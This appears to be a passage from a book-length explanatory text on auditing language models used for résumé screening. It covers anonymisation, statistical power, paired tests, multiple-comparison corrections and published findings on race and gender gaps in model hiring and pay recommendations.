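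Some employers remove names before a person or model reads the applications. To test how well this works, Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles, colleges and other obvious indicators from their Texas teaching applications, then trained a statistical model to predict each applicant's race and gender from what was left. Its predictions were almost as accurate as those made from the original applications. What remains may still contain clues, such as a job that few men do or a recognisable dialect in the interview. Removing the indicators also made little difference to the gaps in GPT-3.5's selection rates.

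*Small Changes, Big Impact* traced models' guesses about ethnicity mainly to the languages that applicants listed, which an employer could easily delete. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether deleting them would be enough to hide an applicant's ethnicity. They wrote 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, listing only English, and varied a paragraph about community work and interests to suggest one of five backgrounds. Nine models identified the intended background about 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues the rate ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model.

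Yet a model that can infer a person's background does not necessarily use the inference. The same clues hardly affected the scores, and any effect common to the minority backgrounds was smaller than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the models also shortlisted every candidate, so their yes-or-no decisions could not have revealed a difference.

The clues that remain after anonymisation also depend on who wrote the résumé. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models. After the researchers anonymised the text and made its wording gender-neutral, ethnicity was hard to recover but gender was still easy, because the models had used a few ordinary words, such as "Sport", more often for one gender.

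### What a null result excludes

In the hiring part of *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, five models made yes-or-no decisions on twelve applicant profiles under 40 names. The callback gap in the main comparison was −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval: −0.5 to +0.2). This is good evidence against a gap of 2 or 3 points for those models, names, profiles and prompts.

The measured gap is weaker evidence about how the models would treat applicants whose race they had recognised, because the study did not measure which race the models associated with each name. If p − q were only 0.3, a measured gap of half a point would correspond to a true gap of about 1.7 points. An auditor can reduce this uncertainty by asking the model, in a separate session, which group it associates with each name. Tonneau and colleagues recommend this check. They also recommend using several realistic cues and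 reporting the result for each one instead of an average.

Some null results rule out very little, even for the names in the study. Young and Matthews's first experiment used two names per group, and the decisions about strong painkillers varied so much that it could have missed a difference of about 20 percentage points.

An audit that uses well-recognised names and finds a precise zero effect can still miss discrimination that works through other clues. A model might ignore the name Jamal but mark down an applicant who volunteers for a Black professional association or speaks in dialect during a recorded interview. Swapping the name would leave that clue in both versions of the application, so both would lose the same number of points. The auditor has to change the clue itself to detect the penalty.

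## How many decisions it takes to detect a gap

For 1,112 jobs, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent two applications with white names and two with Black names. Employers called back 9.4% of the applicants with white names and 6.3% of those with Black names. Someone who saw 100 applicants from each group would expect about nine callbacks for white names and six for Black names. A difference of three callbacks can easily arise by chance, so they could not tell whether names mattered.

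### Two separate groups of applicants

The standard error is roughly how far chance typically moves a measured gap from the true one. If the callback rates are p₁ and p₂ and each group has n applicants, the standard error of the gap is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n). With 100 applicants per group, it is 3.8 percentage points, larger than the true gap of 3.1. In about a quarter of such samples, the Black applicants would receive at least as many callbacks as the white ones.

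Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. At the usual 5% threshold, a test detects a gap if the measured gap is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in total. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

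n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For callback rates of 9.4% and 6.3%, n is about 1,180 applicants per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many applicants.

With 100 applicants per group, the chance of detecting the gap is about 13%. The few samples that did detect it would also exaggerate its size, because a measured gap has to exceed 7.4 points to pass the threshold.

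The warehouse recruiter has even less evidence. The model recommended 44% of the 25 men and 32% of the 25 women, but the standard error of that 12-point gap is almost 14 points. If the true rates were 41% and 38%, the recruiter would need about 4,200 men and 4,200 women to detect the gap, or nearly 170 vacancies of the same size. Detecting a similar gap among Bertrand and Mullainathan's employers took a smaller sample because yes-or-no outcomes vary most when the rate is near 50%. Even with enough vacancies, the recruiter would not know whether the men and women were equally qualified.

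### Why pairs need fewer applications

Submitting the same application under two names removes most of the differences between applicants from the comparison. If both versions succeed or both fail, the pair adds nothing to the callback gap. Only discordant pairs, in which one version succeeds and the other fails, show the gap's direction.

Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white name advances, and c the number in which only the Black name does. The gap is (b − c) / n, where n is the total number of pairs. If the model favours neither group, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The difference b − c then has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √(b + c). McNemar's test divides one by the other:

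z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports these counts for fourteen models, each of which judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, advanced only the white name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. It gave both names the same verdict in the other 94%. The gap is 2.12 percentage points (z = 13.6), far more than chance would produce.

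If a share d of the n pairs are discordant, the standard error of the gap is about √(d/n), so 80% power requires about 2.8² × d / gap² pairs. The table applies this formula to GPT-3.5-turbo and to Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model that slightly favoured Black names. The last column shows how many applications each group would need if the two groups had different applicants.

| Model | Gap (points) | Discordant pairs, of 24,024 | Pairs needed | Unpaired applications needed per group |
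|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 towards white names | 1,396 (5.8%) | about 1,000 | about 2,800 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 towards Black names | 547 (2.3%) | about 4,000 | about 87,000 |

Gemma's gap is less than a third of GPT-3.5-turbo's, which on its own would multiply the required number of pairs by ten. Detecting Gemma's gap takes only four times as many pairs because its verdicts changed less often. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions about videos, likewise points out that the smallest difference a study can reliably detect between two systems depends on how often they disagree as well as on the number of questions.

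Pairing reduces the required sample less when the two things compared are less alike. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, across 40 comparisons between different language models on the same test questions, an unpaired test typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name are much more alike than two models are, which is why pairing reduces the sample so much with Gemma.

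An analysis that ignores the pairing loses this advantage. Arcuschin and colleagues ran an automated search that used between 766 and 2,500 pairs in its final stage, and they detected 52 biases using McNemar's test with a strict threshold. When they calculated 95% confidence intervals for the same biases, 17 of the intervals included zero, probably because they used a formula designed for two separate samples.

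The discordant share is hard to guess before an audit begins, so an auditor may need a small trial run to estimate it. In *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016) calculate sample sizes for McNemar's test, using data from an experiment on how employers treat applicants with misdemeanour arrest records. The company in the earlier example tested 500 past applications and found 41 discordant pairs in one direction and 29 in the other. If that 2.4-point gap were real, the company would need about 1,900 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

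These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues created four pairs for each job advertisement, and a model may respond similarly to applications for the same job. They therefore repeated their analysis treating each advertisement as a single unit, and their main conclusions did not change.

### Fifty swaps by one operator

Suppose an operator uses GPT-3.5-turbo with the same prompt and tries 50 name swaps on similar applications. At a discordant rate of 5.8%, the operator should expect about three changed verdicts and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

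The direction of those changes is much less reliable. Of the 1,396 discordant pairs in the full experiment, 32% favoured the Black name, although the model favoured white names overall. The operator has a 61% chance of finding at least one case that favours the Black name.

Counting all the changed verdicts helps a little. White names will come out ahead in about 62% of such trials and Black names in about 17%. The other 21% will be ties, sometimes because no verdict changed.

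With 50 swaps, McNemar's test has less than a 1% chance of giving the operator a statistically significant result. If changes were equally likely in either direction, five would all go the same way about 6% of the time, so even that result wouldn't be significant at the 5% level. Six changes in the same direction would be, but the operator expects only three changes, and they probably won't all go the same way.

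A single changed verdict should therefore hardly affect the operator's opinion. Suppose the operator thinks it equally likely that the model has GPT-3.5-turbo's bias and that its verdicts change just as often but favour neither group. The first changed verdict favours the white name. This would happen 68% of the time with the biased model and 50% with the other, so the probability of bias rises from 50% to 58%.

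That verdict may still matter to the applicant. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model's answers mostly repeatable, so changing the name probably changed many of these verdicts. But the model may have reacted to something about those two names other than race.

### Running the same name twice

At other temperature settings, some verdicts will change even if the name stays the same. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often this happens with models that make medical decisions. They gave a model 16 invented patient cases ten times each, unchanged, and compared every pair of runs. The decision differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall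 rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

Without such a baseline, an auditor can mistake instability for bias. In a small pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, while repeating the original description changed 5. The comparison was imperfect because the researchers had reworded one prompt in the original run.

The number of changed verdicts is also a poor measure of bias for a mathematical reason. Suppose an application advances with probability p₁ under one name and p₂ under another. The two verdicts differ with probability

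p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = ½[2p₁(1 − p₁) + 2p₂(1 − p₂)] + (p₁ − p₂)²

Half of the part in square brackets is the average rate at which the verdict changes between two runs with the same name. Changing the name increases that rate by only the square of the name's effect.

In the earlier example, a résumé had a 60% chance of advancing under one name and 55% under the other. Two runs under different names give different verdicts 49% of the time, compared with an average of 48.75% for two runs under the same name. An auditor who only counted changed verdicts would see almost no effect, even though the chance of advancing is 5 percentage points lower under the second name.

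McNemar's test can detect this effect because it uses the direction of each change. Over many similar résumés, the decisions would favour the first name in 27% of pairs and the second in 22%. Detecting that difference with 80% power would still take about 1,500 pairs. To show that the name affects the decision on one particular résumé, an auditor would need to run that résumé about 1,500 times under each name.

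Setting the temperature to zero reduces the instability but can misrepresent a system that normally runs at another setting. If a name lowers an application's chance of advancing from 51% to 49%, the model at temperature zero may change its answer from yes to no every time. If another name lowers the chance from 90% to 60%, the model may still answer yes every time, and the audit will miss a much larger effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing at the setting the operator uses. They also found that temperature zero removed all disagreement from three of four models on their own computer, but not from a model they reached over the internet.

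Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) applied a similar baseline to hiring in *Bias in the Tails*. They had four models summarise résumés under eight names and ran each version twice. Changing the name altered the wording slightly more than rerunning the same name did, so the name had some effect beyond the models' ordinary variation. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, changing the name mainly made the decisions unstable and did not consistently favour one group.

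Auditors can also remove some of the randomness from each comparison. Young and Matthews used the same random seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices, for both versions of a case. They still measured how often the models' answers changed when only the seed changed.

### The most striking of many comparisons

People who test a model informally rarely publish all their results. An operator who tries 50 name swaps may post only a screenshot of the one in which the model advanced Emily and rejected Lakisha.

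In a trial of 50 swaps, GPT-3.5-turbo would produce at least one such case 87% of the time. A model whose verdicts changed equally often but favoured neither group would do so 77% of the time. A reader who thought bias was 50% likely before seeing the screenshot should therefore raise that estimate only to 53%. A changed verdict on a single planned swap would have raised it to 58%. The screenshot is weaker evidence because the operator searched for it, and a reader who sees only the screenshot cannot know how many swaps the operator tried.

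Formal audits face the same problem when they test many models, groups and prompts. Arcuschin and colleagues divided the 5% threshold by the number of factors they tested, which is called the Bonferroni correction. Applying it to the fourteen models that Gao and colleagues tested would lower the threshold for p, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no gap, from 0.05 to about 0.0036. The racial gaps for Grok 4.1 Fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (p = 0.041) would then no longer be significant.

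The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. An auditor who can tolerate a few can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported gaps that are false. The usual method, which Benjamini and Hochberg proposed in 1995, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a higher threshold than the one before. With fourteen tests and a 5% limit, the threshold for the ninth-smallest p-value is 9/14 of 5%, or 3.2%. Grok's p-value ranks ninth and is below that threshold, while Gemini's ranks tenth and is above its threshold of 3.6%.

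Young and Matthews controlled the false discovery rate across 1,386 comparisons in their second experiment. If no differences existed, about 69 would have passed an uncorrected 5% threshold by chance. None were significant after correction, nor were any of the 36 comparisons planned for *The Audit Decides the Verdict*.

Correcting for multiple tests makes real gaps harder to detect. At the Bonferroni threshold for fourteen tests, an auditor needs about 80% more pairs to keep the same power. The correction works only if the auditor counts every test, including those left out of the published results.

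### Judging one employer from four applications

An average gap across the labour market doesn't show a regulator which employers to investigate. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2021) asked what a regulator could conclude about an employer that received two white and two Black applications for a job and called back only the white applicants.

They treat each callback as a random trial. For a given job, the employer calls back a white applicant with probability p_w and a Black applicant with probability p_b, and discriminates if the two probabilities differ. If two white and two Black applicants apply, the probability that the employer calls back both white applicants and neither Black applicant is p_w² × (1 − p_b)². This pattern can also occur when p_w and p_b are equal, so the regulator needs to know how common discrimination is across jobs.

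Thousands of other jobs in the same experiment provide that information. Kline and Walters use the distribution of p_w and p_b across jobs as the prior, the regulator's belief about a job before seeing its callbacks. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the job's own callbacks to give a posterior, the updated probability that the job discriminates.

An earlier version of the paper, *Audits as Evidence* (2019), works through an example with Bertrand and Mullainathan's data. Consider only jobs that called back two of their four applicants. A job that ignores race would choose the two white applicants one time in six, because four applicants form six possible pairs. Kline and Walters estimate that at most 56% of these jobs did not discriminate, and 34% of them called only the two white applicants. The probability that a job with this pattern did not discriminate is therefore at most

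(1/6 × 0.56) / 0.34 ≈ 0.27

At least 73% of such jobs discriminated.

The limit of 56% comes from comparing the observed callback patterns with those that non-discriminating jobs would produce. For example, among non-discriminating jobs with two callbacks, both callbacks would go to the Black applicants in one job out of six. If this happened in only 10% of all jobs with two callbacks, at most 60% of those jobs could be non-discriminating. Kline and Walters obtain a tighter limit by requiring a single distribution of callback probabilities to explain all the patterns.

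They also analysed a study by Nunley and colleagues (2015) of 2,305 jobs for recent college graduates. Among the jobs that called back both white applicants and neither Black applicant, they estimate that at least 85% discriminated. A simpler model, in which 17% of all jobs discriminate and do so severely, puts that share at only 62%. These figures conflict, because 62% is below the estimated minimum. That minimum has sampling error, and the simpler model allows only one degree of discrimination. The pattern is suspicious under either approach, but the exact probability of discrimination is uncertain.

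Four applications per job rarely give a regulator enough evidence to act. Kline and Walters used the simpler model to calculate what would happen with five white and five Black applications per job if the regulator investigated only when the probability of discrimination was at least 80%. Of 1,000 jobs, 170 would have employers who discriminate. The regulator would investigate about 13 of these and fewer than two of the other 830. Sending stronger Black applications and weaker white ones would raise the share of discriminatory jobs detected from about 7.5% to 10%.

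Most discriminating jobs would go undetected, but nearly all the jobs flagged would be discriminating. The usual significance test doesn't protect against false accusations in this way. With four applications per job, even a rule that wrongly flags only 1% of non-discriminating jobs would be wrong about most of the jobs it flags, because non-discriminating jobs are so common. The reviewers in the pay-rise experiment faced the same problem when few decisions were unjust.

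Judging an employer partly by the behaviour of others is less unfair than it may seem, because a regulator who ignores the other employers is still assuming, perhaps without realising it, how common discrimination is. If no employer discriminated, for example, even the most suspicious pattern would be a coincidence. Kline and Walters' method makes the assumption explicit and estimates it from data, but it works only if the employer under suspicion resembles those in the original experiment.

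### Grades for 97 companies

Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies, later applied similar methods to whole companies. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) named the companies for the first time and graded 97 of them. It excluded the other eleven because they had contacted too few applicants or advertised too few jobs for a reliable estimate.

Each company received up to 1,000 applications, which was still too few to measure most companies' gaps precisely. On average, companies contacted white applicants about 10% more often than Black applicants, in relative terms. The standard error of each company's estimated gap also averaged about 10%. Twenty-one companies appeared to favour Black applicants, but a statistical test found that chance could explain all of these results.

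Ranking the companies from 1 to 97 would therefore produce many mistakes. The researchers estimate that 27% of all pairs would be in the wrong order. They instead treated a wrong ordering as four times as bad as a correct ordering was good. Under this rule, when two companies are considered alone, one ranks below the other only if the probability that it discriminates more is at least 80%. Otherwise, both get the same grade.

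This rule produced just three grades and reduced the expected share of wrongly ordered pairs to 3.9%. The two companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants an estimated 24% more often than Black applicants, compared with 3% for companies with the best grade.

Industry explained more than half of the variation between companies. When the researchers took industry into account, they could distinguish four grades, and nine companies received the worst one. The expected share of wrongly ordered pairs rose to 5.6%, but the new grades reflected far more of the real differences between companies. Each company's grade also depends partly on how its competitors behave, which puts companies that treat applicants better than the rest of their industry at a disadvantage.

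Kline and colleagues suggest that regulators use the grades to decide where to investigate, but stress that a poor grade is not a finding that a company broke the law. Many of the companies with poor grades were federal contractors, whose employment practices the government can examine.

### When many employers use one model

Some of these methods apply more easily to a screening model than to an employer. Kline and Walters assume that one applicant's callback doesn't depend on the other applicants. They tested this with data from two experiments and found no sign that employers responded to the mix of names they received or stopped calling after the first few applications. But Kline and Walters expect the assumption to fail if a job receives hundreds of fictitious applications. An employer could fill the vacancy or become suspicious, but earlier applications don't affect a model that judges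 each one in a separate session, so an auditor can send it thousands.

With that many applications, the auditor can measure the model's gap directly and hardly needs a prior based on other models. A reliable prior would also be hard to obtain. Kline and Walters could learn from thousands of separate jobs, while Gao and colleagues tested only fourteen models, several from the same companies.

But thousands of answers are not always thousands of independent observations. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which proposes a protocol for auditing language models' brand recommendations, warns that repeated queries to one version of a model provide less information than the same number of independent observations would. A small set of résumés limits precision just as a small set of names does. If the true effect of a name varies between résumés with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, an audit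 with ten résumés will have a standard error of at least 1.6 points (5/√10), however many runs it includes.

The assumption that employers behave independently is the least likely to hold. If 200 employers use the same model with similar prompts, they may all have the same small gap. Suppose each has 250 male and 250 female applicants, and the model advances 41% of the men and 38% of equally qualified women. The standard error of the difference at any one employer is 4.4 points, so hardly any of them could detect the 3-point gap. With all 100,000 applicants combined, the standard error falls to 0.3 points and the gap would be unmistakable.

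Heckman argued that applicants can learn to avoid firms that discriminate, but that is harder if many firms rely on the same model. The harm may also be spread more evenly across those firms than it was across the 108 companies that Kline and colleagues tested, where the fifth with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

The employers' systems will still differ in their prompts, cut-offs and applicants. Evidence of bias at one firm should raise suspicion about others that use the same model, but less so if the gap varies widely between prompts or applicant pools. An auditor can estimate that variation only by testing several prompts and several applicant pools.

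## What audits of language-model screening have found

Researchers have tested dozens of language models as recruiters, with conflicting results. The models favored white or male applicants in some audits, favored women and members of racial minorities in others, and showed almost no difference between groups in a few. Most of the gaps are small. The audits used different models, tasks and names, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong.

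### Preferences for white names and for men

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers rather than writing an answer. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so an employer can use an embedding model like a search engine, ranking résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. This takes much less computing than asking a chatbot about each applicant.

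The researchers used three embedding models, all built on the open-weight Mistral 7B, with 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put various first names, always with the surname Williams, at the top of the résumés. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés closest to it and tested whether one group appeared more often than another. They ran 27 tests for race and 27 for sex, one for each combination of model and occupation.

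The abstract reports a preference for white names in 85.1% of cases. Each case is one of these tests, so white names had a statistically significant advantage in about 23 of the 27. The figure doesn't mean that 85% of Black applicants lost out to white ones, and it doesn't measure the size of the advantage. In a test with 160 selected résumés, a split of 93 to 67 would count the same as a split of 160 to 0.

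Men's names had an advantage in 14 of the 27 tests comparing them with women's names, and women's names had an advantage in three. The results were most one-sided for Black men, whose names were at a disadvantage to white men's names in all 27 tests.

The choice of names strongly affected these results. In the main experiment, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the names of Black men, to reflect the relative size of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan substituted white names that were about as rare as the Black ones, the preference reversed, with Black names favored in 14 tests and white names in six. Matching the names by rarity comes closer to isolating race, though the original set is closer to the names real applicants have. The 85.1% may therefore largely reflect how the models treat rare names, which would still disadvantage Black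 applicants.

In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the chatbot model GPT-3.5. They used one résumé for each of ten occupations, 32 names and three versions of the question, and ran every combination 50 times, which produced 48,000 scores from 1 to 100. When they asked for a general rating, white names scored 0.8 points higher than Hispanic names, 0.9 higher than Black names and 1.1 higher than Asian names. When they asked how likely the model would be to interview or hire the applicant, race had no significant overall effect.

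GPT-3.5 treated racial and gender groups more differently when it wrote résumés than when it scored them. Armstrong and colleagues asked it to write résumés for people identified only by name. The résumés for women's names listed about 16 months less work experience than those for men's names, and no résumé for a Black name included an engineering job. Fifteen of the 80 résumés for Asian names listed work and education in Asia, although the model was told that the person was applying in the United States. None of the résumés for white or Black names listed any foreign experience.

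### Preferences for women and minority applicants

At about the same time, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found the opposite. In *JobFair*, they reported that models scoring résumés were biased against men, and called this "reverse" bias.

Gaebler and colleagues found a similar result with the Texas teaching applications. The published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reports that the models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. According to Knowledge at Wharton, this version covers 11 models, and the differences are often only a few percentage points.

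GPT-3.5 still gave women and minority applicants moderately higher ratings when Gaebler and colleagues changed the task. In one version, they removed the interview transcripts, leaving only the résumé. In another, they asked for ratings without the written summary, and in a third they told the model to follow the EEOC's guidelines on discrimination. The applications were real, unlike those in most audits, but they were all for one occupation in one school district.

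An and colleagues (2025) studied race and sex together by having five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs. In their VoxDev summary, *AI in hiring*, they report that the models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men compared with equally qualified applicants.

An audit that reports race and sex separately can miss bias against Black men in particular. Suppose a model gives an average score of 70 to white men, 71 to white women, 71 to Black women and 69 to Black men. If the groups are the same size, the gap between all Black and all white applicants is half a point, but the gap is a full point among men and zero among women. Black men fared worst in the embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested. Black women's names had an advantage over Black men's in 18 of 27 tests and a disadvantage in four.

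### The same test for fourteen models

These audits are hard to compare because they differ in almost every way. Gao and colleagues put the same questions to fourteen models from eight companies. They took about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, with names from the lists used by Bertrand and Mullainathan and by Kline and colleagues. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a phone interview.

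The test for race used 24,024 pairs per model. The test for sex used 48,048, because it compared men with women among both the Black and the white names. In the table, a negative number means the model favoured white names or men. Parentheses mark gaps that aren't significant after the Bonferroni correction. The share advanced comes from the test for race.

| Model | Released | Share advanced | Advantage for Black names (points) | Advantage for women (points) |
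|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | −2.12 | −1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | (0.35) | 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 0.61 | 1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | 3.01 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | (0.16) | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | (0.37) | (0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | (0.16) | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | 1.04 | 2.12 |
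| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | (0.40) | – |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | 49% | 1.04 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | (0.14) | (−0.11) |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | 0.67 | (0.18) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 1.60 | 0.67 |

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that significantly favoured white names or men. Seven of the thirteen later models favoured Black names by margins that remained significant after correction, and nine of the twelve with results for sex favoured women. The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year before Anthropic released it, but this doesn't affect the main finding.

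GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap of 2.12 percentage points is almost the same as the 2.1 points Kline and colleagues measured among large employers. The resemblance is partly superficial because those employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91%. In relative terms, GPT-3.5-turbo was only about 2% less likely to advance an applicant with a Black name, but roughly a quarter more likely to reject one. Few employers would use a screening model that rejects only one applicant in eleven, and nobody knows whether the gap would have been the same with a stricter standard.

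The test was also simpler than real screening. The prompt gave the employer's name, the job title, the location and the advertisement's date, but did not describe the work or its requirements. The models had to answer in one word, and the researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 family. An employer who asks for a summary or lets the model reason first is using a different procedure. Reasoning removed a racial gap in one of Karvonen and Marks's settings but not in another.

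GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants in the test for race and 45% in the test for sex, although both tests used the same prompt and advertisements, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Something other than the names must have changed between the two tests, so this model's gaps are less reliable than the others. The audit still provides strong evidence that several recent models slightly favour Black names and women when they give quick answers about short profiles. It doesn't report racial gaps separately for men and women, so it can't confirm or rule out the disadvantage for Black men that An and colleagues found.

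### Opposite gaps in different occupations

Gao and colleagues averaged each model's answers over thousands of jobs. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 16 November 2026, found that an average near zero can result from disadvantages for women in some occupations and advantages in others. Its authors registered their plan two years earlier. Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, describes how a team at Bocconi University in Milan planned to ask models to write and screen résumés, telling them the job seeker was a woman or a man, or not mentioning sex.

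According to Antipov's *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026), an account in the Russian technology press, the final study had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. The models stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion, more often in women's résumés than in men's.

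These differences remained after names, pronouns and other direct references to sex were removed. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that a separate program identified from the remaining text, with 81% accuracy, whether a model had written the résumé for a man or a woman.

The models then scored the résumés. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. Across all 98 occupations, these gaps nearly cancelled out, much as the preferences of different companies did in Kline and colleagues' experiment.

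Because the models had also written the résumés, a woman could lose points in two ways. Let S(r, g) be the score for a résumé r labelled with sex g. Let r_w be the résumé that a model writes for a woman, and r_m the one it writes for a man with the same background. The gap between them is

S(r_w, w) − S(r_m, m) = [S(r_w, w) − S(r_w, m)] + [S(r_w, m) − S(r_m, m)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing only the label, which an ordinary correspondence study measures. The second is the effect of the different wording, which such a study excludes by giving both applicants the same text. The Bocconi researchers found that both effects contributed to the gap. An applicant who writes her own résumé avoids the wording effect but is still exposed to the label effect.

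Even a 2.7% difference in scores can matter near a cut-off. When the researchers simulated a first round of selection in the occupations with the fewest women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass. If scores follow a bell curve and half the men pass, a gap of that size requires women's scores to be only 0.12 standard deviations lower than men's.

The researchers also tried to reduce the bias. Detailed facts about a person's education and experience made the written résumés more alike, but didn't remove the bias in scoring. An instruction to be neutral changed little, but one to favour women raised their scores by more than 20%, as Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School explains in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). He adds that, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions.

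Carrasco Farré thinks the opposite gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted one another, and they probably do explain some of the disagreement about sex. Most American schoolteachers are women, so Gaebler and colleagues' result fits the pattern. Armstrong and colleagues had also noticed that women outscored men only when GPT-3.5 was asked about hiring for occupations in which most workers are women. *FAIRE* (2025) found small differences that varied by profession. For example, GPT-4o scored men's résumés slightly lower in human resources and slightly higher in business development.

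But other results don't fit this explanation. The models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured women for jobs in information technology, where most workers are men. One of the embedding models Wilson and Caliskan tested favoured women's names for engineering jobs. The explanation also covers only sex, so it can't account for the disagreement about race.

### Choosing women and recommending lower pay

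The same model can appear to favour different groups depending on what an auditor asks. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used identical résumés for men and women and found that the model was more likely to hire the women and rated them as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for them.

Findings on pay are more consistent than findings on hiring. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) asked models what salary a job candidate should aim for. When the prompt stated the candidate's sex, the models recommended an average of $2,408 more for men, and the recommendation was higher for men in all six combinations of occupation and age. In a second experiment, with 80,000 queries, only the names indicated sex. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, by 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. These standard deviations measure the spread of the model's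 own answers, which may be much narrower than the spread of real salaries.

The Bocconi team found a similar but smaller difference. When the prompt stated the applicant's sex, the models recommended salaries 1.6% lower for women on average, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference reached about $186. When the researchers indicated sex only through names, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, but GPT-5.4 tended to recommend more.

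One possible reason is that when a model is asked about pay, it draws on what it has learned about actual salaries, which are lower for women on average, and when it is asked whom to hire, it draws on discussions of fairness. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the difference between the answers to the two questions is well established. An employer who uses one model for both decisions could interview slightly more women and then offer them lower salaries.

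### The wording of the job advertisement

A screening model also reads the job description, whose wording may affect how the model treats different groups. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, discusses an earlier experiment by Sivakaminathan and Musi. They found that advertisements in male-dominated fields emphasised leadership and technical expertise, and that ChatGPT reproduced this emphasis when it evaluated candidates. The Japanese study contrasts this with the preference for women found in other audits and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the job is described.

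That comparison can't isolate the effect of wording, because advertisements for engineers and nurses also differ in the work they describe and in who usually does it. A better test would keep the job and its requirements the same and change only the style. Kitahara and Yamaguchi came closer to this. They found that phrases about cultural fit lowered the ratings of non-white candidates, though their models weren't deciding whom to interview. The company descriptions that Karvonen and Marks added to their prompts had the opposite effect, shifting the gaps in favour of Black candidates. Wording and context matter, but researchers can't yet predict which group a given advertisement will favour.

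The results of an audit that uses a generic job description, or none, may be wrong for a particular vacancy. Gao and colleagues' prompt didn't describe the work or its requirements, so their results can't show how the same models would respond to a full job advertisement.

### Whether newer models reversed the bias

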